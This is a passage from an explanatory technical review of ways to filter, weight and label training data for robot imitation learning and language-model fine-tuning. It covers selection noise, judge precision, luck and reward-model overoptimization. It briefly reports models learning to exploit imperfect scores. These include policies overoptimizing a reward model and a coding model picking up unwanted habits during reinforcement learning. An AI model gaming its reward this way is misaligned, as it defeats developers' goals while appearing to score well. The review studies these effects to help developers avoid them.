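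Many of the demonstrations the filter removed used particular techniques, such as approaching a strawberry from above or gripping a pen by the edge of its cap. Human reviewers would probably have approved these demonstrations because they worked. Chen, Lessing and colleagues didn't test random subsets of equal size. But in Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments, random subsets always did worse on average than the full data, so removing demonstrations at random probably wouldn't have produced these gains.

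Demo-SCORE has two limits. The first policy must succeed at least occasionally, or the classifier has no successes to learn from. Removing techniques also narrows the range of situations the robot has seen, so the researchers recommend the method only for the last stage of training.

### Scoring smoothness

Running a half-trained robot takes time and can be dangerous, so two groups in 2026 scored the recorded movements instead. Skilled movements tend to be smooth, while hesitation and correction make movement jerky. Kulkarni and colleagues used two measures. Spectral arc length (SAL) breaks the arm's speed into slow and fast oscillations and penalises the fast ones. Trajectory-envelope distance (TED) measures how far the recorded path departs from a smoothed copy of itself, and treats the moments when the gripper makes or breaks contact separately. The table gives success rates in per cent;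 the last two tasks used a real robot.

| Task | Demonstrations kept | TED | SAL | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square nut, mixed operators | 50 of 300 | 75 | 72 | 76 |
| Square nut, better operators | 50 of 100 | 82 | 82 | 78 |
| Hanging a tool | 100 of 200 | 58 | 71 | 63 |
| Two-arm transport, mixed operators | 50 of 300 | 46 | 55 | 39 |
| Two-arm transport, better operators | 25 of 50 | 36 | 54 | 42 |
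| Pushing a block | 100 of 200 | 88 | 84 | 68 |
| Picking and placing | 40 of 80 | 76 | 68 | 76 |

Of these 14 comparisons with the full data, filtering did better in eight, worse in five and the same in one. The better of the two measures nearly always matches or beats the full data, but a developer would have to know in advance which one to use. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest SAL for movements through open space and TED for work that involves a lot of contact. In the first row, training on one sixth of the demonstrations did almost as well as training on all of them, which is still a useful result.

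In *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) scored each demonstration by the total spectral power of the arm's position and removed the half with the highest values. Average success across eight simulated conditions rose from 58% to 74%. Most of the gain came from demonstrations by 15 non-experts. With their demonstrations, success at placing a can rose from 31% to 86% when the policy received exact positions, and from 5% to 21% when it received camera images. With demonstrations from a more skilled group, the changes were much smaller, and in one condition success fell from 87% to 85%.

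It is doubtful that this score measures smoothness. By a standard result called Parseval's theorem, a signal's power added up over all frequencies is proportional to the sum of its squared values:

$$\sum_{k} |X_k|^2 = T \sum_{t} |x_t|^2.$$

The score in Sojib and colleagues' formula therefore depends on the demonstration's length and the arm's position, not on how abruptly the arm moves. Unless their code does something the formula leaves out, the filter may mainly be removing long demonstrations. That could still be a good rule, because the non-experts' demonstrations were longer and contained more trial and error.

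The same experiments tested two more elaborate methods. DemInf estimates how much a demonstration's situations reveal about its actions, and it raised average success from 58% with no filtering to 71%. CUPID estimates each demonstration's effect on the trained policy, and it lowered average success to 53%. With the non-experts' data for fitting the square nut, CUPID reduced success from 44% to 27%. Filtering by human quality labels gave an average of 72%, so the labels worked no better on average than the ten-second calculation.

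Sojib and colleagues also asked five residents of a retirement facility to teach a robot to open a microwave. The four who gave their ages were between 79 and 86. Each resident provided 15 to 20 demonstrations, and the researchers used them to fine-tune π0.5, a general-purpose robot model. Fine-tuning on all of a person's demonstrations gave an average success rate of 15%, and dropping the worst-scoring 40% raised this to 38%. Success improved for all five, though for one only from two trials in 20 to three. With so few demonstrations, a filter that removes the wrong ones leaves little to learn from, and DemInf reduced success for one participant from 35% to 15%.

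### Instruction data and random choice

Studies of language models more often compare their selections with random ones, which are hard to beat. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested five scores that favour difficult examples, such as those whose answers the model assigns a low probability or on which its confidence changes most during training. They fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on 1% to 75% of three multiple-choice datasets. Random subsets were consistently competitive and often did best. Training on half of the data usually worked as well as training on all of it.

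None of the five scores measures whether an answer is good, so these results are evidence against selecting difficult examples but don't show whether selecting good ones would help. Pandia and colleagues attribute the failure to poor coverage. They sorted the examples into clusters of similar content and measured how far each subset's mix of clusters differed from the full dataset's. Models trained on subsets that differed more were less accurate, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. If the calculation pools subsets of different sizes, size would explain some of that correlation, because a larger subset resembles the full data more closely and also gives the model more to learn from.

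They then ignored difficulty, grouped the data into as many clusters as they wanted examples, and took one example from each cluster. On the three multiple-choice datasets, this did about as well as random choice and occasionally better, which makes sense if random subsets already cover a fairly uniform dataset. On Tülu 3, a much more varied public collection of instructions and answers, it beat every other method when the subset was small.

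Cui and colleagues combined coverage with quality on the same collection. Their method represents each example by the concepts it contains and looks for the subset $\mathcal{I}$ that maximises, in simplified form,

$$F(\mathcal{I}) = \sum_f \phi\Big(\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \omega_i z_{if}\Big),$$

where $z_{if}$ is how strongly example $i$ expresses concept $f$, $\omega_i$ is its quality weight and $\phi$ is a function that flattens out as its input grows. If $\phi$ is roughly a square root, the first example of a concept adds 1 to the total and the hundredth adds only 0.05. A mediocre example on a new subject can therefore win a place over an excellent one on a subject that the subset already covers well.

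Cui and colleagues selected 50,000 of Tülu 3's 939,000 examples and fine-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes. At every size, their selection gave a higher average score than both a random 50,000 and the full collection. This is some of the best evidence that selecting instruction data can help, because the study used both controls and started from a large collection. The advantage over other selection methods was largest on the subjective tests, where style may count for more. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the advantage over the main competing method was only about one point. They also cite earlier work in which sophisticated methods didn't always beat random selection at larger scales.

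Smaller studies report gains too. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) selected 8,192 examples by their estimated effect on a sample of the target task. Models trained on them predicted test answers better than models trained on random examples. The advantage was small when the target came from the same collection as the training examples, where a random subset is already representative. Selection is probably more useful when a general log contains only a few records relevant to a specialised task.

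*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that training on a selected 10% of the data gave better results than training on all of it on nearly every test. Different selection methods improved different abilities. For example, one scoring method did better than another on open-ended instructions but worse on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Applying a single "quality" threshold can therefore change what a model is good at, even if the model's average score rises.

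### Keeping the prompt and replacing the answer

A filter that discards a weak answer also discards the prompt, which may have been a good question. A developer can instead keep the question and get a new answer from an expert, a stronger model or the model itself. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on answers that contractors had written to prompts from its customers. Expert answers can be better than anything in the log, but they are expensive. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* suggests that a few may be enough, citing a project called LIMA in which 1,000 carefully chosen examples matched much larger collections.

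The cheaper option is rejection sampling, in which the model answers each prompt several times and the developer trains it on the best attempt. If 10% of a model's answers are excellent, 16 samples include at least one about 81% of the time, but the developer still has to recognise it. Suppose a judge approves 90% of excellent answers, and the developer picks at random from the approved ones, or from all of them if the judge approves none. The chance of ending up with an excellent answer then depends heavily on how many of the other answers the judge approves by mistake:

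| Judge | 1 sample | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 10% | 81% | 99.9% |
| Wrongly approves 1% of other answers | 10% | 74% | 91% |
| Wrongly approves 10% of other answers | 10% | 48% | 50% |

In the last row, generating four times as many answers gains only two points. A judge with a 10% error rate accepts as many ordinary answers as excellent ones, because ordinary answers are nine times as common. For code, running the tests can come close to the accuracy in the first row. For legal advice or an essay, a judge is likely to be less accurate.

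Many developers would drop a prompt if none of its answers passed, which shifts the data towards easy prompts. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with a 50% chance that each answer is good, and half are hard, with a 1% chance. With 16 answers per prompt and a perfect judge, nearly all the easy prompts survive but only 15% of the hard ones, so hard prompts fall from half of the data to about 13%. Sending the failed prompts to an expert would keep them in the data and direct the expensive work to questions the model can't answer.

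Robot developers do something similar when they train on a robot's own successful attempts. Kulkarni and colleagues note that SayCan, a robotics project, kept 12,000 of 276,000 attempts, or about 4%, after checking for success and having people review them. Chen, Lessing and colleagues compared this approach with filtering. Adding the robot's successes to the original demonstrations raised success on the square-nut task from 79.9% to 88.2%, but the robot still copied bad techniques from those demonstrations. Demo-SCORE, which removed unreliable demonstrations and added no new ones, reached 94.4%.

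Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose training also relies on fresh answers. Cursor further trains Kimi K2.5, an open model, on code and then briefly fine-tunes it on selected coding tasks. In the main reinforcement learning stage, the model attempts each task several times in a copy of the real editor. The tasks reflect the most common uses of the product, and no task appears twice. The reward takes account of correctness, brevity and good engineering practice.

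Rejection sampling would train the model to imitate the best attempt and ignore the others. Methods like Cursor's instead compare each attempt's reward with the average for its group, making better attempts more likely and worse ones less likely. If one of four attempts succeeds and gets a reward of 1, while the rest get 0, the average is 0.25, so the success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. The model therefore also learns from the failures, which a filtered dataset would leave out.

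Some versions then divide these advantages by the group's standard deviation, but Cursor skips this step because it exaggerates trivial differences. If one group of attempts has rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, and another has 1, 1, 1 and 0.99, the division gives the last attempt in each group the same advantage, −1.73, although one failed completely and the other was almost perfect.

Cursor measured both the average score and the best score among several attempts, and both rose throughout training. This suggests that the model learned to solve some tasks it had previously failed on every attempt. Researchers have worried that this kind of training only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find, at the expense of variety. Cursor also monitored training for unwanted habits and sometimes added new rewards to discourage them. At one point the model began writing long chains of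 reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the terminal.

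## Why the highest-scoring records are often not the best

Filtering and rejection sampling both depend on a score, and every score contains some error. A record can score highest because it is excellent, because the score overrates it, or because it had a lucky outcome, and choosing the highest-scoring records selects for all three. Usually this only makes a filter less effective than one would expect from its scores. In some experiments, though, the top-scoring records were worse training data than a random sample.

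### Regression to the mean

Suppose each record's true quality $q$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its score is $s = q + e$, where $e$ is an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that in this case simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{s}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

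A record's expected quality is half its score when $\sigma$ is 1 and a fifth of its score when $\sigma$ is 2. High-scoring records are therefore closer to average than they look, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

Plant and animal breeders face the same problem, because they choose parents by measured traits that partly reflect good soil or feed. They use a number called selection intensity, $i$, which is how many standard deviations the selected group's average score lies above the overall mean. For normally distributed scores, it equals the height of the normal curve at the cut-off divided by the share kept, as *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* explains. A table in Groen Kennisnet's *9.5.1 Appendix* lists 1.755 for the top 10% and 2.665 for the top 1%. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$,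 so the average true quality of the selected records is

$$\frac{i\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}{1+\sigma^2} = \frac{i}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}.$$

| Share kept | Records left from a million | Quality, perfect score | Quality, $\sigma = 1$ | Quality, $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 1.76 | 1.24 | 0.78 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 2.67 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 3.96 | 2.80 | 1.77 |

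With $\sigma = 2$, the top 10% by score have an average score of 3.9 but an average quality of 0.78, and only 29% of them are in the top tenth by quality. With $\sigma = 1$, 47% are. Even the noisier filter is much better than random selection, which would give an average quality of 0.

The best threshold also depends on how noisy the score is. Suppose a log has 10,000 records and training on only $k$ of them carries a penalty that shrinks as $k$ grows, as in Kulkarni and colleagues' formula. If the penalty is $50/k$, in the same units as quality, it is 0.05 for the top 10% and 0.5 for the top 1%. With $\sigma = 1$, the top 1% is still better after subtracting the penalty, at 1.38 against 1.19. With $\sigma = 2$, the top 10% is better, at 0.73 against 0.69. The threshold should therefore be looser when the score is noisier, at least in a small log. In a log of a million records, the top 1%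 would be better in both cases.

Developers can make the same mistake when they choose between filters. If they train a model on each of ten filtered datasets and report the best test result, part of that result is luck. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), a study of automatically improving the software around an AI agent, proves that the best of $K$ test scores overstates its true value by at most $s\sqrt{2\ln K}$ on average, where $s$ is the scale of the noise. On the study's 48-task test, scores from single runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points out of 100. With ten candidates, the best score could therefore be too high by up to 4.9 points on average. Averaging four runs of each candidate would halve that limit.

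### Judges and rare records

A judge that accepts 90% of excellent answers and 10% of the rest already made rejection sampling much less effective, and it does worse when excellent records are rarer. If only 5% of a log's 10,000 records are excellent, the judge accepts 450 of those 500 and 950 of the 9,500 others. Its precision, the share of accepted records that are excellent, is then only 32%. That is over six times the share in the raw log, but most of the training data would still be ordinary.

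Recognising every excellent record would raise the judge's precision only to 34%, whereas cutting the share of ordinary records it wrongly accepts from 10% to 0.5% would instead raise it to 90%. When filtering a large log, it therefore matters much more that a judge rarely accepts ordinary records than that it finds every excellent one.

The same arithmetic affects companies looking for rare failures. MagicSchool, an education company, runs 21 automatic evaluators on its product. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports that a 1% false-positive rate is enough for false alarms to far outnumber real failures and overwhelm the analysts who review them. Precision also varies with the data. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested an automatic judge for safety problems in agents with long-term memory. On one type of check, the judge missed no true cases, but its precision was 67% on a dataset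 based on Enron emails and 29% on registrar tasks.

A developer can estimate both acceptance rates from a small human-labeled sample, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes, and use them to correct the judge's overall count. In the example, the judge accepts 14% of the log. The true share of excellent records is that figure minus the 10% rate of wrong acceptances, divided by the difference between the two rates, or $(0.14-0.10)/(0.90-0.10) = 5\%$.

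*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. Such a judge overestimates a model's accuracy whenever the true figure is below 75%, and it would call 33% of the example log excellent. Correcting for these error rates recovers the overall share of excellent records but doesn't show which records are excellent, so it helps much more with evaluation than with filtering.

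### Records that won by luck

An outcome such as a win or a profit seems safer than a judge's opinion, but it can also mislead. In Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), *You Can't Count on Luck*, a player chooses between three actions. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. If a player chooses at random, a third of the records with a payoff of 1 come from that gamble. A model that imitates those records gambles a third of the time and averages

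$$\tfrac{1}{3}(-2.5) + \tfrac{2}{3}(1) \approx -0.17,$$

although the safe action would have given it 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because the filter removes every losing gamble and the remaining records show a gamble that always pays.

Stricter filtering can make this worse. Suppose a trading log contains equal numbers of trades from two strategies. The steady one returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 5%, and the wild one returns 0% on average with a standard deviation of 30%. About 20% of the wild trades return more than 25%, compared with about 1 in 30,000 of the steady trades. A filter that keeps only trades above 25% would therefore train the model almost entirely on the worse strategy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that asking for high returns selects actions with a high upper tail rather than a high expectation.

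*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) argues that such failures happen when the filter's definition of success differs from the developer's real goal. In the gambling game, "paid 1" ignores the size of the losses. If success is all that matters, imitating successful records improves on the original behaviour, though sometimes only slightly. For example, if contributors take two actions equally often, and one works 60% of the time and the other 40%, the successful records contain the two actions in a ratio of 60 to 40. A model that imitates these records succeeds 52% of the time, up from 50%. This is a good answer to the claim that luck makes such filters harmful in general, but it also shows that they help little when chance decides most outcomes.

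The remedy is to judge a decision by its expected outcome. If many records show the same choice in the same situation, a developer can average their results and keep the choices with the best averages. In the gambling game, the safe action has a much higher average. Most situations in a long game occur only once, so Paster and colleagues developed ESPER, which groups similar attempts. One network assigns each attempt to a cluster, while another tries to predict the game's next state. Training penalises clusters that make this prediction easier, since they must contain information about chance events. ESPER then replaces each attempt's payoff with its cluster's average.

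The researchers tested ESPER on 2048, a sliding-number puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, using records from an expert program and a random one. A model that learned from individual payoffs reached the target tile in 57% of games, and using all 5 million recorded steps instead of 5% of them made no difference. With ESPER's averages, the model reached it in 81%. The method depends on predicting how the game behaves, and conversations with people would be much harder to predict.

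Chance also affects language-model agents. *Divergent Paths* (2026) took agents' attempts at a simulated medical diagnosis test and had the same model make its final diagnosis again from the evidence it had already collected. Whether the diagnosis was correct usually didn't change, but for weaker models it was close to a coin toss in a substantial minority of attempts. Filtering those attempts by outcome therefore partly selects for luck. When a developer can rerun a task, averaging the results of several runs is an easy improvement, and *Write, Execute, Refine* (2026) does this when comparing written instructions for agents.

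Outcome filters also discard good decisions that happened to fail. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, had models write a lesson from a past run, then gave it to a fresh session choosing between two tools of known reliability. When the better tool had failed by chance, the session chose the worse one in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when it was given an irrelevant note instead. Lucky successes of the worse tool had no comparable effect. These models were reading notes, not training on records, but the result is a warning that models can learn the wrong lesson from bad luck as well as good.

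### When stricter selection backfires

Regression to the mean makes selected records worse on average than their scores suggest, but in the normal model a higher score still means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues found that with real scores, this relationship can fail altogether. Human labels were too expensive for their experiment, so they used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large one, then used rejection sampling, keeping whichever of $n$ answers a small reward model scored highest.

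As $n$ grew, the large model's score for the chosen answers first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. The large model's score, measured as the gain over a random answer, followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The researchers chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Choosing the best of $n$ answers is roughly as strict as keeping the top $1/n$ of a log, so a top-1% filter corresponds to $n = 100$. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. It can also push much further than a filter, because it isn't limited to answers already in the log and the model can learn to exploit the score.

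Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the reward model may keep scoring them higher after the extra length has stopped helping. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of preference data can support this kind of selection. Their theory puts the best achievable gain at roughly

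$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ measures how far selection moves the answers from the original model's. In best-of-$n$ selection $K$ is about $\ln n - 1$, so a developer shouldn't let $n$ grow much faster than the number of relevant comparisons. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons fitted the formula well, though for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. The returns are small: 500 times as much data increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

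A few very large scoring errors can also ruin a strict filter. Suppose a score is perfect except for a glitch that adds 10 points to one record in 1,000, regardless of quality. The top 10% of records then have an average quality of 1.74, and the top 1% have an average of 2.43. The top 0.1% are almost all records with the glitch, so their average quality is about 0, the same as the raw log's.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result for heavy-tailed errors, which take extreme values much more often than normally distributed errors do. If the errors are heavy-tailed enough compared with true quality, the average quality of records scoring above a threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the average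 rises without limit.

Kwa and colleagues also checked two reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. That is fairly reassuring about those models, but they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. Scores based on money or popularity seem more likely to have heavy tails, since a few trades or posts often account for most of the total.

The effect of stricter filtering varies between web-text filters. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) trained models on the same amount of text, 40 gigabytes, at each of several levels of strictness. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks first improved and then declined. Gao suggests regression to the mean as the cause, but that alone wouldn't make stricter filtering harmful. The paper's other experiment offers a better explanation. After the filter had discarded about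 60% of the pages, the share of remaining text that resembled books fell sharply, probably because the classifier had learned to prefer pages like those in one reference collection.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) examines classifiers that rank a page by how much more likely it is in a high-quality reference collection than on the web at large. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on a set of school science questions, though a filter based on mathematical web pages hurt when it was too strict. Models trained on the filtered text often became worse at predicting the reference text itself. Because of how it ranks pages, such a classifier works mainly by removing pages typical of the web, and doesn't necessarily find pages that resemble the reference collection. Most of these experiments used only the science questions, so they don't show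 that strict filtering is safe for other abilities.

The clearest failure involved scores that estimate each example's effect on the trained model. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) used them to choose 1,000 examples from a mixture of school maths problems and general instructions. All 1,000 were maths problems of similar length. The resulting model got 26.3% of a maths test right, compared with 38.9% for a model trained on random examples. Using the same scores to select within separate groups of examples reversed the result, so the scores contained useful information.

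Language-model judges also have systematic biases, and a strict filter can concentrate whatever they favour. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured 12 of these biases, including those caused by an answer's length, position and appeals to authority. Even strong judges were highly susceptible to several, although the models it names, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a way to correct a judge's confidence for many kinds of answer at once, for example where it is overconfident about answers from its own model family. The correction reduced the biases and improved the judge's predictions on several sets of paired answers.

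### More scores, other judges and looser thresholds

Scoring each record several times reduces random error. If $m$ scores each have an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

With $\sigma = 2$, averaging four scores with independent errors raises the average quality of the top 10% from 0.78 to 1.24. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, averaging four scores raises it only to 0.94, and adding more scores can't raise it above 1.01. As with voting, averaging can't remove errors that the scores share, such as those caused by human raters' preference for familiar text.

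Different judges share many errors as well. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate the number of independent judges that a panel of $n$ is worth as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Ten judgements from five small open models, each prompted in two ways, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate on one test, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine older models from seven families were equivalent to about two. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while nine independent judges who agreed would almost always have been right. On two of the three main datasets, the best single judge clearly beat the majority vote.

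In the earlier example with 5% excellent records, requiring two judges to accept a record would raise precision from 32% to 81% if the judges were independent. If the correlation of 0.56 applied equally to their decisions on excellent and ordinary records, precision would reach only 43%.

A second judge is probably more useful for checking the finished model. *Less is More* (2026) used a score called AlignScore to select examples for training models to summarise scientific papers. The selected examples gave better overall results than random subsets of the same size. But the model trained on all 100,000 examples scored highest on G-Eval, a different judge, which AlignScore alone would not have shown.

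Checks that don't depend on a model's opinion are better still, such as running code or having experts grade a random sample of the kept and discarded records. Hossain and colleagues used 100 human-labelled examples to choose how to combine judges' votes on each of eight factuality datasets. Plain majority voting beat the more elaborate methods on all eight.

A looser threshold is an easy way to limit the harm from a noisy or biased score. *CritiQ* (2025) samples records with probability proportional to $e^{s/\tau}$, where $s$ is the score, so records with middling scores can still be selected. A higher $\tau$ makes the selection less strict. *Train on Validation (ToV)* compared a dataset of only top-scoring examples with one half filled at random. The half-random version did better in three of five instruction-tuning setups and worse in the other two. Randomness alone isn't enough, since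 the filter Gao tested also let some low-scoring pages through at random, and accuracy still fell when it discarded too much.

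## Weighting and labelling records instead of discarding them

A developer can keep every record instead of loosening a filter's threshold, and either give the better records more weight or label each one with its quality. Both approaches let the model learn from records that a filter would discard. In the two studies below that tried both, labels mostly worked better than weights, but a label for a given level of quality helps little if few records in the data are at that level.

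### Exponential weights

Weighted imitation training minimises

$$-\sum_i w_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad w_i = e^{s_i/\beta},$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for the recorded answer, $s_i$ is the record's score and $\beta$ sets how much scores matter. This is reward-weighted regression, which Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, trace to a 2007 paper by Peters and Schaal.

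The exponential comes from a trade-off. A developer wants answers with high scores, but also wants the model to stay near the logged answers, since nobody has checked the scores of answers unlike them. If $\mu$ is the distribution of logged answers, the goal for each prompt is to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, s(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}.$$

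The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here used as a penalty for leaving the data. Because $s = \beta \log e^{s/\beta}$, the whole expression equals

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)\, e^{s(x,y)/\beta}},$$

which is highest when $\pi$ is proportional to the denominator. The best model therefore gives each answer its share of the log multiplied by $e^{s/\beta}$. The log already supplies answers in proportion to $\mu$, so training on them with weights of $e^{s/\beta}$ aims at that model.

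With a very large $\beta$, all the weights are close to 1 and the result is plain imitation. As $\beta$ approaches zero, only the highest-scoring records count, as with a strict filter. The table applies this weighting to the earlier log with 10% expert answers (10 points), 60% ordinary ones (6) and 30% poor ones (2).

| $\beta$ | Expert share of weight | Ordinary | Poor | Average score | Effective sample size |
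|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 10% | 60% | 30% | 5.2 | 100% |
| 10 | 16% | 63% | 21% | 5.8 | 94% |
| 4 | 28% | 61% | 11% | 6.7 | 70% |
| 2 | 54% | 43% | 3% | 8.0 | 31% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 9.6 | 12% |
| Near zero | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10.0 | 10% |

Records can also be weighted by the reward itself, as in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021). In this log, that would raise the average only to 6.3, with an effective sample size of 82%.

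### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make training noisier, because a few records have most of the influence. Suppose each record gives an independent measurement of something, always with variance $v$. The average of $n$ equally weighted measurements has variance $v/n$, while a weighted average has variance $v\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$. The two match when

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

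With $\beta = 2$, a million records from the example are worth about 314,000 equally weighted ones, although the model still has to process the full million.

Weighting uses the data fairly efficiently here, with an effective sample size of 31% of the log. A filter that reached the same average score of 8.0 would keep only 20% of the log, made up of every expert answer and about one in six ordinary ones.

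That advantage depends on the scores having only three levels. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_s$, exponential weights raise the average score by $\sigma_s^2/\beta$ and leave an effective share of $e^{-\sigma_s^2/\beta^2}$ of the data. Setting $\beta = \sigma_s$ raises the average by one standard deviation and leaves 37%, while a filter that raises it by the same amount keeps 38%. Halving $\beta$ raises the average by two standard deviations but leaves only 1.8%, where a filter would keep about 6%. With strong selection, exponential weighting can waste more data than a filter because a few of the highest-scoring records get most of the weight.

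A scoring error can have the same effect. With $\beta = 2$, an error that adds 10 points multiplies a record's weight by 148. Peng and colleagues capped the weights because very large ones made training unstable, and a cap also limits the damage from scoring errors.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Another problem with raw scores is that some prompts are easier than others. Suppose answers to an easy prompt score 8 or 9, and answers to a hard one score 2 or 5. With $\beta = 2$, the worse answer to the easy prompt gets a weight of 55, while the better answer to the hard prompt gets only 12. Training would concentrate on easy prompts, much as rejection sampling does when it drops the prompts that have no good answer.

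Peng and colleagues replace the score with the advantage, as Cursor's training does, but they use a second network to predict the average score for each situation. In the example, subtracting averages of 8.5 and 3.5 changes the two weights to 0.8 and 2.1, so the good answer to the hard prompt now counts for more.

The method beat reward-weighted regression on all six simulated control tasks it was tested on. On one walking task, its average return (total reward) was 5,813, compared with 406 for reward-weighted regression. Removing one component at a time showed that subtracting the average and reusing older data both mattered a lot. In those tests the policy kept collecting new data, which a developer working from a stored log can't do. But on fixed datasets of a million steps each, the method matched or outperformed the policy that had produced the data.

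### Training on everything with a label

Labelled records all get equal weight in training, and the user asks the model for the quality they want. With accurate "expert", "ordinary" and "poor" labels and enough data, the model in the running example would give only expert answers when asked for them, and those answers would average 10. It could still learn grammar, facts and subject matter from the other 90% of the log.

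Coarse or wrong labels remove much of this benefit. If a single "good" label covered both expert and ordinary answers, asking the model for a good answer would produce an expert one only 14% of the time. Labels from an unreliable judge also mix ordinary answers with expert ones, as a filter based on that judge would.

Sometimes the label is the contributor's skill. Tangkaratt and colleagues point out that when skill is known, a developer can train one model to represent each contributor's behaviour separately, then select the experts' behaviour. When skill is unknown, the developer has to estimate it, for example from a few demonstrations that an expert has ranked. WildChat records which model wrote each answer, so a developer could easily label GPT-4's answers and ask the trained model for answers with that label, though this would help only to the extent that those answers are better.

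### Asking for a high return

In games and robotics, the label is often the return that an attempt went on to achieve. Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues compared with filtering, works this way. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) explain in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the user sets a target return at the start and the software subtracts each step's reward from it, so the label is always the amount still to be earned.

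Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) show in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* that, with unlimited data, a model trained on records labelled with their return takes each action as often as contributors did in the attempts that achieved the requested return. A model trained only on successful attempts likewise takes each action as often as contributors did in those attempts. The two methods therefore aim at similar behaviour, and the researchers found similar error bounds for them. With limited data, labelling lets the model learn from weaker attempts too, but the task is harder because the model must learn how to behave at every level of return.

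They also proved that, even with unlimited data, the average return can fall short of the request by up to

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, each worth between 0 and 1 point, $\epsilon$ is the chance that an action has an unexpected result, and $\alpha$ is the share of attempts in the data that achieved the requested return. With ten steps and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of 10 if a tenth of attempts achieved the requested return. If only a hundredth did, the limit is 10.2 points, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum score. Requests therefore work best when actions rarely have unexpected results and the data contains many examples of what the user asks for.

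Long tasks make such examples scarce. Suppose a task has ten decisions and contributors get each one right 10% of the time. Only one attempt in 10 billion gets all ten right, so the log almost certainly contains none, though it has many examples of each right decision. Methods that estimate the value of individual steps can combine those examples, which training on whole-attempt labels can't do. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' experiments, these methods did much better on mazes where the useful pieces were spread across different attempts. Return labels did well on only 25 human demonstrations of handling a pen. Those demonstrations were already good, and their coverage was too small for one of the two value-based methods to learn stably.

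### Labelling good and bad sentences

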